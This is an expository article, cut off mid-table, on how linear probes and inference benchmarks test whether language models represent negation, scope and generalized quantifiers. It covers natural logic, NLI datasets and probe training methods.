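# Linear probing of language models for negation and quantifiers

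## What negation and quantifiers do, and what it would take to represent them

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude turn text into long lists of numbers and compute with them. To work out what the numbers stand for, interpretability researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the numbers alone. Words like "not", "every" and "no" are hard to study this way because they change what the rest of the sentence commits a speaker to, rather than naming anything themselves. A probe that distinguishes negated from affirmative sentences may be detecting the effect of the negation, the presence of the word "not", or an answer the model is about to give that happens to go with negation in the test sentences. Telling these cases apart is the main problem of the subject, and researchers have worked on it far more for negation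 than for quantifiers.

### The vectors inside a language model

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then reworks each token's vector separately. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

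vector after layer *n* = vector after layer *n* − 1 + output of layer *n*

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. The smaller version of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in many of the early experiments, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. In a model that generates text, the last token's hidden state after the final layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

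Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so information about the word "not" is present at its own position from the input embedding onward and can persist through many layers even if the model doesn't use it. In a model that generates text, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so in "The dog did not run" the hidden state at "dog" cannot carry any information about the negation. In BERT it can, because each token's hidden state also depends on the tokens after it.

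### Negation and its scope

Logicians treat negation as an operator, a function that reverses a statement's truth value. If "It is raining" is true, "It is not raining" is false. The operator also applies to its own output (*Negation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015), so two negations cancel.

*Scope* (Richard, 1998) defines the scope of an operator as the part of the sentence it governs. In "I do not call customer service often", an example from *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026), the scope of "not" is "call customer service often".

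Two sentences with the same words can differ in meaning because of scope. "With no job will I be happy" means that no job would satisfy the speaker, while "With no job I will be happy" means that unemployment would. "Everybody didn't leave" is ambiguous even though its word order is fixed. It can mean that everyone stayed, with the negation inside the scope of "everybody", or that not everyone left, with the negation outside it. A detector for the word "n't" gives the same result on both readings.

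Ordinary negation is also more varied than the logical operator. English expresses it with adverbs ("never"), quantifiers ("nobody", "few") and prefixes ("unwise"), which do not all work the same way. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" cannot both be false, but "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" can, if he is middling. A dataset that mixes "not wise" with "unwise" therefore mixes two operations. Negated sentences also usually have an extra word, they are less informative ("Paris isn't the capital of Spain" leaves open what is), and people mostly use them to deny something that somebody has said or might think. So a comparison of negated with affirmative text reflects differences in length, rarity and tone of denial as well as polarity (whether a sentence affirms or denies an event).

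### Quantifiers as relations between sets

"Not" takes one input. "Every" takes two, one from the noun and one from the verb phrase. Generalized quantifier theory, the standard account in linguistics and logic, treats both inputs as sets and the quantifier as a relation between them. With *A* for the set the noun picks out and *B* for the set the verb phrase picks out, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) gives these definitions:

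- every(*A*, *B*): *A* is a subset of *B*
- some(*A*, *B*): *A* and *B* share at least one member
- no(*A*, *B*): *A* and *B* share no member
- not every(*A*, *B*): *A* is not a subset of *B*

Suppose there are three dogs and two of them are running. Then "Some dogs are running" and "Not every dog is running" are true, while "Every dog is running" and "No dog is running" are false. "Most dogs are running" is also true, because "most" requires the members of *A* inside *B* to outnumber those outside it, and here two dogs are running and one is not.

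Semanticists call *A* the restriction and *B* the scope, but "scope" already has another meaning, so "first argument" and "second argument" are clearer. Swapping the arguments changes the meaning with "every", since "Every dog is a pet" and "Every pet is a dog" are different claims, but not with "some" or "no". "Not every" is the negation of "every", and "no" is the negation of "some", so a sentence can contain a full negation without containing "not".

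Monotonicity links quantifiers to inference. An argument position is upward monotone if replacing the word there with a more general one keeps a true sentence true, and downward monotone if replacing it with a more specific one does. The following pattern holds because all dogs are animals and everything that runs fast runs.

| Quantifier | First argument (dog / animal) | Second argument (run fast / run) |
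|---|---|---|
| every | downward: "Every animal runs" gives "Every dog runs" | upward: "Every dog runs fast" gives "Every dog runs" |
| some | upward: "Some dog runs" gives "Some animal runs" | upward: "Some dog runs fast" gives "Some dog runs" |
| no | downward: "No animal runs" gives "No dog runs" | downward: "No dog runs" gives "No dog runs fast" |
| not every | upward: "Not every dog runs" gives "Not every animal runs" | downward: "Not every dog runs" gives "Not every dog runs fast" |

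Each entry follows from the definitions. For example, "every" is downward in its first argument because if all animals are among the runners, and all dogs are among the animals, then all dogs are among the runners. Together, the four quantifiers cover every combination of upward and downward. "Every" is particularly useful to an experimenter because its first argument is downward even though the sentence contains no negative word. A probe for downward contexts that responds only to "not" and "no" will fail there. Some quantifiers don't fit the scheme. "Most" is upward in its second argument but neither upward nor downward in its first, and neither argument of "exactly three" is upward or downward.

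English grammar also depends on monotonicity. The word "ever" needs a downward context, so "No one will ever succeed" is a normal sentence and "Someone will ever succeed" is not. A network that learns to predict words could therefore lower its error by tracking monotonicity, even if its training never requires reasoning about sets.

When operators are nested, their effects multiply like plus and minus signs. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) gives the example "Nobody can enter without pants". Pants are a kind of clothes. "Without" is downward and reverses that relation, "can" is upward and preserves it, and "nobody" is downward and reverses it again. The two reversals cancel, so the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes".

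### From word relations to inference labels

The natural language inference (NLI) task tests such patterns. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the negation of the hypothesis follows, and neutral if neither does. Given the premise "Every dog is running", the correct label is entailment for "Every dog is moving", contradiction for "Some dog is not running", and neutral for "Every dog is running fast".

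One way to solve the task is to translate both sentences into formal logic and search for a proof. This approach is brittle. MacCartney and Manning cite an earlier system of this type that found proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems in one standard test. Natural logic, which they extend, infers directly on the sentences, using the relation between the words that differ and the monotonicity of their context. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, describe a context as a sentence with a gap, such as "I ate some *x* for breakfast". Replacing "apples" with "fruit" preserves truth if the gap is upward monotone, and the reverse replacement preserves truth if it is downward monotone.

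Negation is the simplest downward context. "Dance" entails "move", since all dancing is moving, but "not move" entails "not dance". Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built a dataset called MoNLI around this reversal. In one of its pairs, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and the label in the other direction is neutral. Without "not", the two labels are swapped. A procedure can label the whole dataset correctly by looking up the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". It doesn't have to identify what the "not" applies to, so a perfect score on MoNLI is no evidence that a model tracks scope.

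Because of this reversal, no weighted sum of the word relation and the context direction can separate entailment from neutral. Let *r* be +1 if the hypothesis has the more general word and −1 if it has the more specific one, and let *m* be +1 for an upward context and −1 for a downward one. The label is entailment exactly when *r* × *m* is +1. Suppose a score *ar* + *bm* + *c* were positive for entailment and negative for neutral. The scores at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) would both be positive, and they add up to 2*c*, so *c* would be positive. The scores at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) would both be negative, but they also add up to 2*c*, so *c* would be negative, which is a contradiction. For a linear probe to read off the label, the hidden state must therefore represent the combination of the word relation and the negation, not just each along its own direction.

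MoNLI uses only entailment and neutral, because a more general or more specific word never produces a contradiction by itself. For contradictions natural logic needs relations of exclusion. MacCartney and Manning work with seven relations in all:

| Relation between two expressions | Example | NLI label if it holds from premise to hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | couch, sofa | entailment |
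| forward entailment | crow, bird | entailment |
| negation (exclusive, and nothing left over) | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| alternation (exclusive, with other options) | cat, dog | contradiction |
| reverse entailment | European, French | neutral |
| cover (overlapping, and nothing left over) | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| independence | hungry, hippo | neutral |

Their method edits the premise into the hypothesis one step at a time and tracks the relation as it goes. It can turn "Stimpy is a cat" into "Stimpy is not a poodle" in three steps. Swapping "cat" for "dog" gives alternation. Inserting "not" gives negation, and alternation followed by negation amounts to forward entailment, since whatever is a cat is not a dog. Swapping "dog" for the more specific "poodle" is reverse entailment on its own but forward entailment under "not", so the premise entails the hypothesis.

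When a sentence has several quantifiers, the calculation forms a tree. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses a dataset of such sentences, in which "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". (The second sentence means that every angry baker eats some bread.) The natural logic procedure compares the two object nouns, then the object phrases with their quantifiers, then the verb phrases, and so on up to the full sentences. Each branching point of the tree has an intermediate result that a researcher can look for inside a network.

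### Systematicity in behavior and in representations

A system can give the right labels without going through any such tree, and people have long disagreed about how much that matters. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against the idea that neural networks could serve as a theory of the mind. Their argument starts from systematicity, which means that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". If people learned languages from a giant phrase book, they could learn any line without learning the rest. Somebody might then know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not how to say that it is on Granny's mat.

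Their explanation is that both sentences consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that a word contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs, which they call the principle of compositionality. A more common version of the principle is that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, warn that this version is close to empty without a theory of the parts and how they combine. Generalized quantifiers and natural logic provide such a theory for "not" and "every".

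One step in Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument also applies to current work on directions in activation space. They consider a network that represents a belief as a set of active features, where the features mark each person's role only as agent or patient. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" then activates the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Similarly, a hidden state that is a plain sum of directions for "dog", "cat", "run", "sleep" and "not" is the same for "The dog is not running and the cat is sleeping" as for "The dog is running and the cat is not sleeping". Adding a separate feature for every combination would fix this, but would require about as many features as there are sentences.

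The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the chief opponents in the debate, proposed multiplying a vector for each role by a vector for whatever fills it, then adding the products. Unlike a plain sum, the total preserves which filler belongs to which role. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can implement a system with structured symbols, but they denied that the network design explains the structure.

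Correct behavior therefore does not settle whether a model represents negation and quantifiers. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with just four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A speaker with a list of all four would use the language perfectly and with complete systematicity, but the list would not explain why it has four entries rather than three. They interpret the 1988 challenge as a demand to explain why every mind of a certain kind has the full set, and they hold that neural networks still have not met it. Their conceptual point applies to large language models, but their negative results do not carry over directly, because the experiments used small transformers that other researchers had trained on artificial languages.

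Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioral from representational systematicity in a way that experiments can use. Behavioral systematicity is success on new combinations of familiar parts, and representational systematicity is a property of the internal states that produce the behavior. If a test has shortcuts, success on it is no evidence about representations. They mention animals that seemed to grasp "same" and "different" but were responding to how varied the items in a display were. Success on a test without shortcuts is much better evidence, though confirming the inference still requires examining the internal states. A model that fails may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and not use them.

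Vegner and colleagues treat whether a given model has systematic representations as an empirical question that interpretability research can answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas would still want to know why the model had to turn out that way. Probes and interventions on trained models help answer the first question but provide little evidence about the second.

### Five criteria

For negation and quantifiers, the empirical question splits into five. A bare trace of the word is enough to satisfy the first criterion, but none of the other four:

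1. Detection: the hidden states show that a marker such as "not" or "no" is present.
2. Scope: they show which part of the sentence the marker applies to.
3. Generality: the code for the operator is the same across different words for it and different contents under it.
4. Result: the hidden states contain the outcome of applying the operator to its content, such as the reversed entailment or the changed truth value.
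5. Use: the model's output depends on that outcome.

Detecting negation is easy because the starting vector of "not" already differs from that of every other word. Identifying its scope is a separate ability, and Yanaka and Yamamoto have evidence that it can be weaker. They gave GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B prompts with ten solved examples of a task, extracted a vector summarizing the task from the activations, and inserted it into the model's run on a new sentence without examples. Among sentences that the model had solved with the examples, this restored up to about 90% of correct answers in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B when the task was to find the negation word, but only between 0% and 50% when the task was to give the scope. Part of the gap may arise because a scope is usually several words long, but the effect stayed weak in GPT-J-6B even when the answer was only the last word of the scope.

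The principle of compositionality implies that a representation of negation should be general. "Not", "never" and "nobody" should share something, and "not" should do the same thing in "not dancing" as in "not holding plants". If negation made a model reverse the entailment between "dance" and "move" but not the one between "flowers" and "plants", the model would have the sort of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no human mind has. The sameness need only be approximate. They admit that idioms such as "kicked the bucket" are exceptions, and negation also varies, as in "unwise". The requirement is stricter for quantifiers, because a common code for downward monotonicity would have to cover both arguments of "no" and the first argument of "every", but not the second argument of "every".

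The product *r* × *m* illustrates what the result criterion adds. A model could represent the word relation and the negation perfectly, in a form that generalizes to every new word, and still never multiply them. If a linear probe recovers the product on word pairs it was not trained on, some earlier step has combined the two values. The combination might still be incidental, since each layer mixes its inputs nonlinearly and may make many products readable that no later layer uses.

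Only the use criterion rules that out, and no probe can show that it is met. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. The same thing happens in networks that were not designed to show it. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a transformer had to recombine hidden variables to solve a task. The variables were readable from its activations, but the model did not use them on combinations unlike those in its training, and it failed. It succeeded only after the experimenters added a second network that took the decoded variables as explicit input.

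## Behavioral evidence from inference benchmarks

Most of what researchers know about negation and quantifiers in language models comes from the models' answers, not their activations. Those answers are hard to interpret, partly because a model can do well on the most popular datasets while mishandling or ignoring negation. Most published scores are for models released before 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. The benchmark designs and the patterns of error remain more relevant than the scores.

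### Negation words as a shortcut

Most early work uses two datasets, SNLI and MNLI (also called MultiNLI). SNLI has about 569,000 sentence pairs with premises from photo captions, and MNLI has about 432,000 with premises from ten genres of speech and writing. For each premise, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be true. Adding a negation is an easy way to contradict a sentence. One worker, given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

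Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much such habits give away. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, so that it never saw what the hypotheses were supposed to follow from or contradict. It still labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of one MNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

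PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

The value is positive if the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were all strong signs of contradiction. However, the most common of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI occurs in only 7.6% of the contradictory hypotheses. The classifier's accuracy comes from combining many weak cues, including the length of the hypothesis and words like "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo.

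*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses an MNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 contain one of the four negation words and are labeled entailment. If a model never chose entailment when it saw one of these words, this rule would make it mislabel less than 1% of its training examples. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral pairs with negation words, as one would expect if they took the words as a sign of contradiction.

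Full NLI models, which see the premise, also benefit from the cues. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier labeled correctly and pairs that it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the first part of SNLI and 72.7% on the second, so it did not rely on cues alone, but its overall accuracy of 86.5% overstates its ability at inference. Cleaning the data is also difficult, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" turns the word into a cue for the neutral and entailment labels. Probes trained on such data have the same problem, since a direction that separates contradiction from entailment may partly encode the presence of "never".

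A second weakness is that negation in these datasets is often rare or irrelevant to the label. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, used an automatic detector and found negation in 1.2% of SNLI sentences and 22.6% of MNLI sentences. The rate in ordinary English ranged from 8.7% in Wikipedia to 29.9% in written conversations. They also read 100 pairs with negation from each dataset and found that removing the negation would not change the label in 48% of the SNLI pairs and 52% of the MNLI pairs. For example, a sentence saying that a man with no shirt is performing with a baton entails that he is doing things with a baton, and it still would if he were wearing a shirt. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, found the same scarcity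 across eight datasets for six language tasks.

To build a test in which negation matters, Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs each from SNLI, MNLI and the older RTE dataset. They added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and labeled the resulting 4,500 pairs by hand. The new labels do not follow mechanically from the old ones. For example, "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers". Negating only the hypothesis gives a contradiction. Negating the premise gives a neutral pair, whether or not the hypothesis is also negated, because people who are not working on computers may or may not be near them.

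After training on MNLI, RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's design and more training, correctly labeled 88.0% of the original MNLI pairs that contain negation but only 66.7% of the new ones. On the new SNLI pairs it scored 51.9%, below the 56.5% it would have scored by always answering neutral. Further training on 70% of the new pairs raised its score on the remaining SNLI pairs from 52.0% to 75.3%. On the remaining MNLI pairs, where the sentences are longer and more varied, the score rose only from 64.0% to 67.3%. It should have risen more if the model had learned a general rule for "not" from the extra examples.

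### Tests in which the operator decides the label

Adding "not" to a main verb is only the simplest kind of negation. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, covered a wider range of operators in the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which has 5,382 pairs. In one pair, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" entails "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll", because "hardly ever" creates a downward context. For most of the dataset, software worked out the direction of each position in a sentence, crowd workers made the phrase in that position more specific, and other workers judged the resulting pair. The researchers kept only the pairs where all three judges agreed with the label predicted by monotonicity, which were 22% of 15,339 candidates. Many of the rejected pairs presumably contained unnatural sentences, but some of these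 inferences are difficult for people too.

Five NLI models, including BERT, all scored under 55%. On downward pairs they did worse than a program that always gives the majority answer, although always answering entailment would be right for 63% of those pairs. Scores that low suggest a systematic bias more than guessing. SNLI is a likely source of this bias. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of its entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can learn from this that removing words keeps a sentence true and adding them does not, which is the upward pattern. When Yanaka and colleagues added training examples, the models improved in whichever direction was more common in those examples and got worse in the other. A model that had learned how "hardly ever" affects its context could improve in one direction without getting worse in the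 other.

*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong et al., 2022) tests negation that covers less than a whole clause. For example, "They saw not one but three dolphins" contains "not" but still says that they saw dolphins. The paper's test suite, NaN-NLI, takes such sentences from a reference grammar of English and pairs each with about five hypotheses that reuse nearly all of its words. In one pair, the premise "I found his story not wholly convincing" usually means that the story was partly convincing, so it contradicts the hypothesis "I found his story wholly not convincing". The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so a model that ignores word order cannot tell them apart.

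RoBERTa labeled that pair entailment, even after training on MNLI and on the negated MNLI pairs from Hossain and colleagues. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall with a maximum of 1, was 0.63 over the 258 pairs. It labeled every hypothesis correctly for only 14 of the 48 premises. On the 133 pairs that also involve quantities, F1 was 0.49. Given that "not one, not two, but three" people made a mistake, the model correctly inferred that more than two did, but wrongly inferred that more than three did.

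ScoNe-NLI is the most useful design for studying negation scope. She, Bowman and colleagues (*ScoNe*, 2023) built it from the negated half of MoNLI by turning each item into six pairs with zero, one or two negations, which may or may not apply to the word that changes between premise and hypothesis. In the example below, the hypothesis replaces "horse" with "racehorse". The scores are percentages for all 1,202 items per condition or for a held-out subset, and guessing would give 50.

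| Premise | Correct label | DeBERTa, standard NLI training | DeBERTa, MoNLI added | InstructGPT, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cowboy fell off a horse" | neutral | 82.0 | 96.2 | 99 |
| "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse" | neutral | 86.0 | 87.5 | 97 |
| "The cowboy, who was not very old, was not proud that he fell …" | neutral | 81.5 | 99.5 | 98 |
| "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" | neutral | 91.0 | 8.9 | 89 |
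| "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" | entailment | 5.0 | 100.0 | 69 |
| "… did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not too important" | entailment | 5.0 | 100.0 | 43 |

A program that ignores negation gets the first four rows right and the last two wrong, for an average of about 67%. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, behaved almost exactly like that program after standard NLI training. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, averaged 82%, but it was nearly perfect on the conditions without any effective negation and worse than guessing on the last row.

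After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa failed only where two negations cancel. Reversing the word relation at every "not" is enough to solve MoNLI, but that rule would fail the second row, where DeBERTa scored 87.5%. Its labels fit the rule "reverse if at least one negation applies to the word", which accounts for scope but gets double negation wrong. They would also fit a shallower rule, "reverse if 'did not' comes directly before the verb". After training on ScoNe-NLI, DeBERTa scored 100% in every row, including on nouns not in its training data.

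### Quantifiers: fewer tests and more disputed ones

*Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard, 2022) reports that about 10% of the hypotheses in standard NLI datasets contain quantifiers. Models were only slightly less accurate on pairs with these hypotheses. BERT scored 83.3%, compared with 84.4% on all pairs, and RoBERTa scored 85.5%, compared with 87.3%. BERT did about ten points worse with "most" and "few", but those figures are based on only 78 and 46 examples, and the sentences may have been harder for other reasons. Cui and colleagues therefore built GQNLI, a test set of deliberately difficult quantifier problems, and found that models were far from robust on it, especially where quantifiers interact with negation.

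One reported error, from a Spanish translation of MNLI, shows how hard such mistakes are to interpret. The premise is that more than three people were injured in a crash, and the hypothesis is that four people were involved. The correct label is neutral, but the model answered entailment. That answer is wrong if "four" means exactly four, but the hypothesis follows if it means at least four, as numbers often do in ordinary speech. The model may have handled "more than three" correctly and interpreted "four" differently from the annotators.

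Other researchers skip inference labels and look at which words a model predicts. *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative, on pairs of sentences with a blank, such as "All insects have …" and "No insect has …". The sentences in a pair are inconsistent with each other, so a model that understands them should fill the blanks differently. BERT's first choice was the same in 46% of the pairs that differed in negation, 50% of those that differed in "and" versus "or", and 27% of those that differed in a quantifier. In experiments from 2026, newer models also often gave the same answer when a sentence was negated.

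The measure can overstate or understate a model's failures. Some of the quantifier pairs contrast "all" with "some", and "All cars have wheels" and "Some cars have wheels" are inconsistent only if "some" means "some but not all". If "some" has its plain logical meaning, overlap on these pairs is not evidence of failure. ALBERT had less overlap than BERT on negation and quantifiers, and so a better score, largely because it gave similar words for every affirmative sentence and similar words for every negative one, regardless of content.

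A dispute about "few" turned on a similar flaw. Michaelov and Bergen (2022) had used 960 sentences such as "Most postmen carry mail" and "Few postmen carry oil" and compared the surprisal of the last word. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context:

*S*(word | context) = −log *p*(word | context)

In one test, a model was right about "few" if it gave "oil" a higher probability than "mail" after "Few postmen carry", so that the surprisal *S*(oil | Few postmen carry) was lower than *S*(mail | Few postmen carry). Larger models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, recomputed the comparison with the quantifier deleted, and the curve of accuracy against model size looked almost the same. The test had measured how strongly models associate postmen with carrying mail,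 and this association is stronger in larger models.

Gupta's alternative test compares the same word after different quantifiers. "Mail" should be more surprising after "Few postmen carry" than after "Most postmen carry", and "oil" should be less surprising. Larger models did better on this test, though the best, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, reached only about 61%. So the inverse scaling for "few" came from the method used to measure it. Gupta also compared each quantified phrase with the same phrase without a quantifier, and reported inverse scaling for "most" instead. That result is less convincing, because "Postmen carry" already introduces a generalization about postmen. Adding "most" hardly changes what should come next, so we shouldn't expect a good model to raise the probability of "mail" much.

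World knowledge matters less if the prompt includes all the facts. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) wrote 18,360 such prompts in *GQG*. In one, 49 of 50 apples are large and 1 is small, and the question is whether less than half of the apples are large. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters scored between 46% and 52%. The largest scored 48%. Its reported precision and recall imply that it answered "true" about 96% of the time, so its answers reveal very little about how it represents "less than half".

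The most demanding test combines quantifiers. In *Q-COMP*, Sun and Venant (2026) describe scenes of six shapes in French, including which shapes are connected, and ask for every object that fits a phrase such as "triangle connected to all the diamonds connected to at least one circle". Answering requires finding the diamonds connected to a circle, then the triangles connected to every one of those diamonds. The phrases contain one to four nested quantifiers. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model and the best of the five they tested, got 98% right with one quantifier, 71% with two and 30% with four.

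Sun and Venant take this fall as a sign that the models do not process quantifiers compositionally, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. A system that applied the right rule at every level, but made a mistake about a third of the time at each added level, would produce nearly the same numbers. The errors at depth two were also concentrated in one case, with 36 of the 41 they analyzed involving the quantifier *aucun* ("no") applied to an empty set. In a scene without triangles, every circle is "connected to no triangle", but GPT-4o tended to answer that no circle qualifies. After training on descriptions with one and two quantifiers, the open model Qwen2.5-14B improved from 23% to 40% on descriptions with four, though Sun and Venant caution that it may have learned biases that happen to work at every depth.

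Sentences with two quantifiers can be ambiguous in scope. "Every child climbed a tree" can mean that each child climbed a tree, possibly a different one, or that they all climbed the same tree. The first is the surface reading, which follows the order of the words, and the second is the inverse reading. For "A child climbed every tree", the surface reading is that a single child climbed all the trees. In *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) placed such sentences after short stories that fit one reading or the other, and compared the surprisal of the sentence in the two settings for seven models, none larger than 7 billion parameters.

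With "every … a" in English, six of the seven models clearly favored the surface reading, as people do. With "a … every", the four models that distinguished the readings all favored the inverse one, unlike people. In both cases, the models preferred the story in which different children climb different trees. A general preference for "every" taking wide scope would explain this, but so would a closer match in wording between those stories and the test sentences, which would not require the models to represent scope. *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2026) reports that results shift when the model takes on the persona of a monolingual or bilingual speaker, so the preferences are not a fixed property of a model.

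### What a label leaves open

A wrong answer can follow from a mostly correct computation. In one of Sun and Venant's scenes, which contained no squares, GPT-4o had to find the diamonds connected to no square that was connected to at least two diamonds. GPT-4o wrote that the scene had no squares, so no diamond could be connected to one. Every diamond was therefore a correct answer, but GPT-4o concluded that none qualified. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of the activations, but if the hidden states contained the right set of squares at that point, a score of zero for the item would not show it.

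A model can also do badly on a test because of its format, even if it has the ability being tested. She et al. suspected that InstructGPT did badly on ScoNe-NLI because its training had included few texts that look like inference problems. They wrote 74 sets of unfinished stories that call for similar inferences. In one, Glen is not a fan of learning math and discovers that his new school requires calculus. InstructGPT wrote coherent continuations for 92% of the stories without examples and 95% with four examples. The stories are easier in some respects, since they never require two negations to cancel, and the model could predict Glen's disappointment from the gloomy tone of the first sentence alone. But the gap between the story and NLI results is large enough that the NLI score alone would be a poor measure of how well the model handles negation.

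A perfect score also doesn't show which method a model uses. She et al. give two programs that label every ScoNe-NLI pair correctly. One checks separately whether each negation applies to the changed word, and reverses the word relation if exactly one does. The other counts the negations that apply and reverses the relation if the count is one. More test sentences can rule out a shortcut, but these two programs give the same label for every pair with at most two negations, so no such pair can show which of them DeBERTa follows after training, if either. The programs differ only in their intermediate results, which are two yes-or-no values for the first and a number from zero to two for the second. If DeBERTa follows one of these programs, its hidden states must encode that program's intermediate results, and researchers can look for them there.

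## How a linear probe is trained and controlled

A linear probe for these intermediate results is easy to train, but a high score is much harder to interpret, because a probe for negation can succeed in several ways that don't involve composition.

### The procedure

To probe for whether a phrase is negated, a researcher first collects sentences and labels each one affirmative or negated, then chooses a layer and a token. In a model that generates text, the token can't come before "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, use the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian" in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Sometimes the phrase has no separate token after the negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), on multilingual models, mentions Chinese expressions like 不高 ("not tall") that form a single token, so the token's identity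 already shows that the phrase is negated.

Next, the researcher runs the model on every sentence without changing its weights and saves the hidden state *h* at the chosen layer and token. The probe is

*p*(label | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has a row of weights for each label, *b* has a constant for each label, and the softmax function converts the resulting scores into probabilities. With two labels, this is logistic regression, and the probe predicts "negated" if *w* · *h* + *b* is positive, where *w* is a single vector of weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable, usually with a penalty on large weights (regularization).

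A probe's accuracy on its training sentences is little evidence that it has found a regularity, because a linear rule can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when the hidden states have more dimensions than there are training examples. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong post, describes probes trained on 2,400 statements about cities, using hidden states with 5,120 dimensions. Only a test on sentences outside the training set can show whether such a probe has found a regularity.

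A sentence and its negation should also stay in the same part of the data when the researcher splits it into training and test sets. The city statements came in affirmative and negated versions, one true and one false, and the post's author split them without keeping the versions together. If more true than false statements about India land in the training set by chance, the test set has more false ones, and a probe that learned to associate "India" with truth does worse than guessing. The author thinks this is why some probes scored below 50%. Keeping related items together prevents the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this when training probes to identify the language of 250 math problems in eleven languages, always putting all eleven versions of a problem in the same part of the data.

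There are also simpler ways to get the weights. A mean-difference probe subtracts the average affirmative hidden state from the average negated one:

*w* = *μ*(negated) − *μ*(affirmative)

Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference between the group means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues first compress the hidden states to two dimensions and then apply discriminant analysis. The methods can produce quite different directions from the same data. Logistic regression may rely on a small but consistent difference, while the mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the groups, such as sentence length.

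### Two polarities and their product

A small example shows what a linear probe can reveal about composition. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, study a task in which a model reads an assumption and a claim and says whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. When both sentences describe the same event, the answer depends only on their polarities. Let *p* be the polarity of the assumption and *q* that of the claim, with +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated:

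| Assumption | Claim | *p* | *q* | *p* × *q* | Claim is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited Rome | John visited Rome | +1 | +1 | +1 | true |
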